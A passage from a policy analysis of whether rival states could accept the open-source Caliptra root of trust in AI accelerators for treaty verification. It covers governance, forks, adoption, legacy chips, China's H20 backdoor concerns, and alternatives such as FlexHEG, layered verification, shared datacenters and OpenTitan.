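Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no chip can be expected to withstand a state's attacks indefinitely, and proposes aiming for evidence of tampering instead, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Treaty proposals often put accelerators in sealed enclosures for this reason. Inspectors could apply the sampling arithmetic here too. If the host had opened 10,000 of the 50,000 packages, 14 accelerators picked at random from the racks would very probably include an opened one, which a laboratory could identify if the opening had left recognisable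 marks.

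## Whether rival states could both accept Caliptra

Chip inspections are useful only if the accelerators contain Caliptra in the first place. The last condition for relying on it was that both sides would accept the chip and install it. For that, each government would need to believe that the design is neutral, which could mean any of the following:

- Both sides can read it.
- Neither side controls it.
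- Accepting it costs both sides about the same.

The United States publishes the format of its GPS signals, so anyone can build a receiver, but the US Space Force runs the satellites. China and the European Union each built their own satellite navigation system to avoid depending on GPS.

### Reading the design

Caliptra does best on openness to inspection. A Chinese government laboratory can download the RTL and firmware, run the tests and join the project's public meetings without paying or asking permission. Only Caliptra itself is open, though, and the rest of the accelerator is usually secret.

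A Chinese reviewer may also be suspicious of the algorithms. CHIPS Alliance advertises Caliptra's quantum-resistant cryptography as compliant with CNSA 2.0, a list of algorithms approved by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Compliance helps companies sell to the US government. However, documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator approved by NIST, the US standards body, which withdrew the generator in 2014. Some cryptographers also distrust P-384, the curve that Caliptra uses for ECDSA, because the NSA never fully explained how it chose one of the curve's constants.

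The best reply is that the NSA would also have to break the second, quantum-resistant signature that Caliptra requires. ML-DSA is one of the two options for that signature. A team of mostly European researchers designed the algorithm behind it, and cryptographers around the world tried to break that algorithm during a public competition.

### Who decides what goes into Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA make up Caliptra's technical committee. According to CHIPS Alliance, the committee decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so any three members can approve a change and any two can block one. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use the Caliptra trademark. Outsiders can contribute code after signing a licensing agreement, but this doesn't give them a vote.

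These rules protect the four companies from one another but don't protect China from the US government, because all four are headquartered in the United States.

Chinese organisations are represented in CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra. The alliance's *Governance* lists representatives of VeriSilicon, a chip-design company based in Shanghai, and ISCAS, the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on its governing board. The board sets policy for the whole alliance but leaves day-to-day decisions to each project, so these seats don't carry a vote on Caliptra's committee.

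An undated and apparently older board list from CHIPS Alliance also includes Alibaba and Futurewei, Huawei's US research company. Neither was on the list in July 2026. Companies leave such boards for many reasons, so their absence is only weak evidence of a political split.

The alliance belongs to the Linux Foundation, which is also American. In October 2024, developers of the Linux kernel, the foundation's best-known project, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of official maintainers, citing legal compliance. Chinese contributors to Caliptra could lose their roles in the same way if US sanctions required it.

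One possible remedy is to follow RISC-V International, which maintains the open instruction set that Caliptra's processor uses and moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure foreign members. The parties to an agreement could ask for the Caliptra trademark and code repository to move out of the United States too, and for both sides to have committee seats. But the four companies would still be subject to US law, and their engineers would still write much of the code.

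Controlling the project is also of limited use. The committee can't change the ROM in existing chips or take back published code, and it doesn't sign firmware, which is up to each chip's vendor and owner. The US government might pressure the companies to slip a flaw into the next release or delay a fix, but the parties could name one release in the agreement and accept later changes only after both had reviewed them. A hidden flaw would then have to get past Chinese reviewers, who could still miss it.

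The parties should not rely on the project's own announcements to learn about flaws. The Caliptra project is its own numbering authority for public vulnerability records, which makes it easier for companies to handle reports but also lets the project decide which of its flaws receive a number.

The alliance may also lack the resources to support a treaty for decades. In CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*, the board announced that the alliance would operate without a general manager that year and raise membership fees by 25 per cent to build reserves. The parties could pay for maintenance themselves, which would be cheap compared with buying a large cluster.

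### A Chinese version of Caliptra

If China disliked the project's direction, it could fork Caliptra, meaning copy it and develop the copy separately, as the Apache 2.0 licence allows. Soon after the launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips* reported that "Proprietary/OEM-signed forked firmware is not allowed" because the founders wanted to avoid fragmentation. But the founders can enforce that rule only by withholding the trademark or refusing to buy the chips.

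A Chinese vendor might need a fork of Caliptra even if it did not object to the founders, because China has its own national standards for signatures (SM2) and hashes (SM3) and requires approved cryptography in some important systems. In 2025 China also began inviting proposals for its own quantum-resistant algorithms.

Suppose a vendor replaced SHA-384 with SM3 and ECDSA with SM2. SM3 produces a 256-bit hash instead of a 384-bit one, so the PCRs, certificates and key hashes in the fuses would change. An inspector would need separate software to replay the logs. The compiled firmware would also differ, so the two sides could no longer share one list of reference values, and the vendor would have to adapt every security fix from the original project. Earlier audits would cover only the unchanged code.

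A less drastic option is to leave Caliptra unmodified and add the Chinese check outside it. In passive mode, for example, the accelerator's own start-up code could verify an SM2 signature before handing the firmware to Caliptra. This might satisfy Chinese rules while keeping Caliptra's hashes and reports the same on both sides' chips.

A fork wouldn't ruin an agreement if the fork's source code were public and its reports followed an agreed format, but inspectors would have two designs to study. The freedom to fork also protects China against American control, since China could keep using the last release it trusted if the project's maintainers turned hostile.

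The parties would need a way to test whether a chip behaves as the design specifies. In early 2026, CHIPS Alliance was only exploring a conformance or certification programme for Caliptra.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

In 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft planned to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024 and that AMD would follow soon after. It also expected both cloud companies to require Caliptra in processors, network chips and storage controllers from their suppliers.

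Supporters of the project have reported "broad adoption" since version 1.0 (Bryankel, October 2025) and "widespread adoption in many device types", including chips for cloud computing, memory and storage (Mains 2026, *CHIPS Alliance 2025*). Neither named a specific chip. ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance*, from around the same time, reported that no vendor had yet announced a product line with Caliptra, but predicted that adoption would speed up in 2026.

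The table shows what vendors and the press have said about some of the likeliest candidates.

| Chip or company | What is public | Does that account name Caliptra as part of the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Attestation rooted in hardware | No |
| AMD's Venice server processor | An "enhanced root of trust" | No |
| Microsoft's Azure servers | A separate security chip in every new server in 2025 | No |
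| Axiado's server-security chip | The company describes its own Caliptra integration | Yes |
| InnoGrit's storage controllers | The company joined CHIPS Alliance in 2025 | No |

NVIDIA helped found Caliptra but already has a proprietary root of trust for each of its chip families, and ABI Research expects the company to keep both options open. According to *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA offers attestation on three generations of GPU. An inspector could use that system today but couldn't read all of its code.

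StorageReview reported that Venice's root of trust supports RSA-4K, an older signature algorithm that Caliptra doesn't use to check firmware, so at least part of that root of trust is probably AMD's own design. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, presented Caliptra as part of Microsoft's security design, but the chip that Microsoft said went into every new server was the Azure Integrated HSM, which protects encryption keys.

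Axiado says it has demonstrated its Caliptra implementation with servers that use AMD processors. Its chip protects the server and doesn't train models, so it is the wrong kind of chip for a treaty on accelerators.

Some accelerators may contain Caliptra without any public announcement, since companies don't always say whose security blocks they use. CHIPS Alliance says engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung are due to speak in Caliptra-related sessions at the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit, which suggests that the companies take it seriously. Governments could ask the vendors which accelerators contain it. Until the vendors answer, an agreement would have to treat Caliptra as a feature of future accelerators.

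No Chinese accelerator maker appears to have announced that it uses Caliptra. InnoGrit is the closest case among the alliance's recent members. Mujtaba's *InnoGrit Unveils IG5686 PCI Gen6 SSD Controller* calls it a Chinese manufacturer, while StorageReview's *InnoGrit Comes Out Of Stealth With New SSD Controllers* puts its headquarters in San Jose. InnoGrit makes storage drive controllers, and joining the alliance doesn't mean it uses Caliptra.

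China has its own standard for separate security chips, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which uses Chinese national cryptographic algorithms. Such a chip can record what a server loaded, but like any chip outside the accelerator, it depends on other components to report what the accelerator loaded.

Pressure from Google and Microsoft could eventually bring Caliptra into most American datacenter chips. Companies such as Huawei that don't sell accelerators to Google or Microsoft wouldn't face that pressure, so their governments would have to require Caliptra.

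### Old accelerators

Even if every new accelerator contained Caliptra starting tomorrow, the old ones would remain in use. Large cloud companies typically depreciate servers over five or six years, and a host could run them for longer.

Suppose a host doubles its purchases of computing capacity every year, retires accelerators after six years, and buys only hardware that contains Caliptra from year 0 onward.

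| Years after the switch | Capacity of the old accelerators (year 0 = 100) | Their share of the host's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 98 | 49% |
| 2 | 95 | 24% |
| 3 | 89 | 11% |
| 4 | 76 | 5% |
| 5 | 51 | 2% |
| 6 | 0 | 0% |

After three years the old accelerators make up only 11 per cent of the total, but they still have 89 per cent of their original capacity, so the host could use them to train almost as large a model as it could before the switch. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, the inspector has to account for them until they are gone.

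The parties could scrap old accelerators, move them to buildings where inspectors watch them, or attach separate monitoring devices. NVIDIA's own attestation could cover some of the old accelerators if both sides accepted it, but China has reasons not to.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American experts had described NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In the following weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from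 buying the H20.

The calls in Congress included the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May 2025. The bill would require exporters of advanced AI chips to add a way of checking each chip's location, and to tell the US Commerce Department if a chip had been diverted. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, also recommended exploring location checks. The Chinese regulator acted while the bill was still pending, and Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. In December 2025, NVIDIA described location software that customers could choose to install, and said that it had no way to shut chips down.

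A Chinese official could raise the same concerns about Caliptra:

- Hidden access. Open code helps answer this for Caliptra itself, but the regulator asked about the whole H20. Caliptra would be a tiny part of such a chip, so NVIDIA could hand over every line of its code and still leave most of the question unanswered.
- Tracking. Caliptra gives each chip a permanent identity that the vendor has certified, which is one of the things a location check needs. But Caliptra has no network connection of its own. Requests reach it through the host's servers, so the host can block requests that the agreement doesn't cover.
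- Remote shutdown. Caliptra keeps running if the vendor stops signing updates. But a vendor could make other parts of the accelerator depend on its regular permission, and open Caliptra code wouldn't reveal this.

A newer specification, written by engineers from Google and AMD, might ease the concern about tracking. It lets datacenter operators install their own identity certificates, independent of the vendor's. CHIPS Alliance says that projects such as Caliptra are expected to adopt the specification, and that a device's request for such a certificate ties the new key to the device's proven identity and measured state. The treaty body could issue these certificates at enrolment, so it wouldn't need the vendor's certificate for every check. The chip would still hold its permanent identity, so the host would still need to control who could send it requests.

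The United States might also promise not to use treaty reports to enforce its export controls. China couldn't verify that promise, but it could watch for American actions that only those reports could explain.

The H20 dispute was about one-sided obligations, since Congress was considering rules for chips in China but not for chips in American datacenters. A treaty would require both countries to answer the same questions about their own accelerators. Under those terms, Chinese officials might accept what they rejected from a supplier acting under another government's rules, although they may also have had commercial reasons for steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

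### What each side would have to give up

Accepting Caliptra would have different drawbacks for each side. For the United States, the main one is that inspectors from a rival state would want to see layout files and the firmware around Caliptra, and to dismantle accelerators. NVIDIA and its competitors regard much of what this would reveal as valuable trade secrets. The United States also has a far larger number of advanced accelerators than China, so it would have more to enrol, replace or monitor.

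China would have to build a design controlled by American companies into its own accelerators, or buy accelerators whose sale the US government can block. Dismantling Chinese chips would also show the United States how advanced China's factories are. Commercial laboratories already buy Huawei's products, open them and publish some of this information, so dismantling the chips may reveal only a little more.

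The most equal arrangement would have each country install Caliptra in accelerators designed by its own companies. But each government could then order both signers to approve firmware that lifts the limits. Importing accelerators from the inspector's country avoids this but makes the host dependent on a rival supplier. The parties therefore can't easily have an arrangement that treats them equally and also keeps either government from overriding the limits. A vendor from a third country isn't a ready alternative because the leading accelerator designers are American or Chinese.

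One way around this would be to give the treaty body a share of the signing keys for both countries' chips, so that each side would lose the same freedom. The United States could also allow the sale of some restricted accelerators to China if they were enrolled under the agreement, which would give China something in return for depending on a foreign vendor. A third option, explored in much of the research on AI treaty verification, would be to rely less on evidence from the accelerators themselves and more on evidence from devices that both sides built together.

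### Treaty designs that use less trust in the accelerator

The main proposals concern functions such as attestation and tamper protection, not particular products, so none of them needs Caliptra specifically. A root of trust like Caliptra would have a different role in each.

| Design | Role of a root of trust in the accelerator | Effect of a secret flaw in it |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Part of the foundation | Serious, unless the surrounding device detects the result |
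| Six layers of verification | One of several supports | Loss of one layer |
| Narrow-purpose devices and a shared datacenter | Helpful in some places | Small for evidence collected outside the accelerator |
| Inspectors with extensive access | Mostly a way to reduce visits | Small while inspectors are present |

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (**FlexHEG**), which would attach an auditable "guarantee processor" to each accelerator to monitor its use, and put the hardware in a secure enclosure to protect it from tampering. The processor could check, for instance, whether a training run had stayed under an agreed limit, and report the result without revealing the model. Its design would be open source, and the parties could update its rules.

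Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of agreement that could use this hardware. In one, the devices provide evidence, and governments decide what to do about violations. In the other, the devices enforce international rules delivered in signed updates. Whoever signs those updates would control a great deal of the world's computing power, so governments would probably want to share the signing key among several of them.

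The guarantee processor would need its own root of trust, because it also starts by loading firmware. Caliptra or OpenTitan could serve as one. The accelerator would need a root of trust too, so that the guarantee processor could verify that it was attached to the right chip running the right firmware.

The main objection to FlexHEG is that the enclosure, like a Caliptra chip, would spend years unsupervised in the host's possession. Its designers can reply that checking a random sample for signs of tampering would help here too. The proposal still needs hardware that no one has yet produced at scale, and it doesn't help with accelerators already in service unless the parties can retrofit them.

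Baker and colleagues, whose warning about decoy roots of trust applies directly to Caliptra, describe six layers of verification. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a host would have to defeat several of them to hide a large violation.

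Caliptra would belong to the first layer, where its weaknesses would matter less than in a scheme that relied on boot reports alone. If a host used a ROM flaw to run forbidden firmware, the devices on the network might still record the unexpected traffic, and an engineer might still report it.

The layers would be less independent if the parties used Caliptra in both the accelerators and the monitoring devices, which also need a root of trust. A single flaw could then defeat up to three layers. Baker and colleagues also caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious testing.

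Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe an approach based on **narrow-purpose devices and a shared datacenter**. Devices built only for verification would collect evidence about the host's computing. A datacenter that both sides had checked would then analyse the evidence, so neither would have to hand its secrets to the other. The datacenter could, for instance, repeat part of a training run and compare the results with the host's records.

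A simple, single-purpose device is easier to inspect than an accelerator, and the evidence it collects doesn't depend on the accelerator's own report. Caliptra might be more useful inside the shared datacenter. Both sides could watch the building from the day the first machine arrived, so the host would never have unsupervised access to the chips. The parties would also need far fewer accelerators there than in all the host's clusters, so they could dismantle a larger share of them.

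A host could evade the devices by running part of a forbidden workload on undeclared machines or over connections without a device. Caliptra wouldn't solve this either, but human inspectors might find the extra cables.

Inspectors with extensive access could make much of this hardware unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart, who doubt the security of existing chips, emphasise that greater access, such as datacenter inspections, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An inspector in the building can count accelerators, trace cables and ask to see what a cluster is doing.

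Governments may find foreign inspectors harder to accept than hardware attestation, especially in datacenters that also do military work. But inspections don't require a new generation of accelerators, so the parties could start with inspections and make them less frequent as they came to trust the hardware. Caliptra would then make verification less intrusive, and the agreement wouldn't depend on it at the beginning.

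### OpenTitan as an alternative

All four designs could use OpenTitan for some of their roots of trust. It is a separate chip, so it can go into a monitoring device or on a server's circuit board without changing the accelerator.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the OpenTitan chip was shipping in Chromebooks and that Google expected to deploy it in its datacenters later in the year. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night. Google had worked on the chip with others for seven years, which is a useful indication of how long a jointly built treaty chip might take if the parties started from nothing.

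Its governance would also be easier to accept in some respects, because lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains the project. Google started it and remains heavily involved, so a Chinese reviewer would still see American influence. The first chip's manufacturer, Nuvoton, is Taiwanese, which could be awkward for Beijing. However, the licence lets anyone have the design made elsewhere, so the parties could choose a factory together and use an older process whose chips are easier to inspect.

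Google says that ownership transfer in OpenTitan "helps to move away from co-signing", leaving the owner in control of its own updates. Under a treaty, the choice of owner therefore matters even more than it does with Caliptra. If the host owned the chip, it could change the firmware without anyone else's signature. If the treaty body owned it, no vendor or vendor's government would have a say in updates, which may suit two states that distrust each other's companies.

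The first generation checks its firmware with SLH-DSA, a hash-based, quantum-resistant algorithm. Google plans to add ML-DSA for signed boot and attestation in the second generation, which was in development in March 2026. An agreement meant to last for decades should probably wait for that version or require that inspectors be able to replace the chips.

OpenTitan can't replace Caliptra inside the accelerator, because a separate chip can't directly check which firmware the accelerator's small processors have loaded. The two could work together, with Caliptra reporting from inside the accelerator and OpenTitan protecting the devices that monitor it from outside. This would make it harder for one flaw to defeat both, but the designs aren't fully independent. Google says other engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, and according to CHIPS Alliance, lowRISC helped develop the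 tests for Caliptra 2.2. The parties would need to identify the circuits the two designs share and examine those most closely, since a flaw in a shared circuit could affect both the accelerator's report and the device meant to check it.
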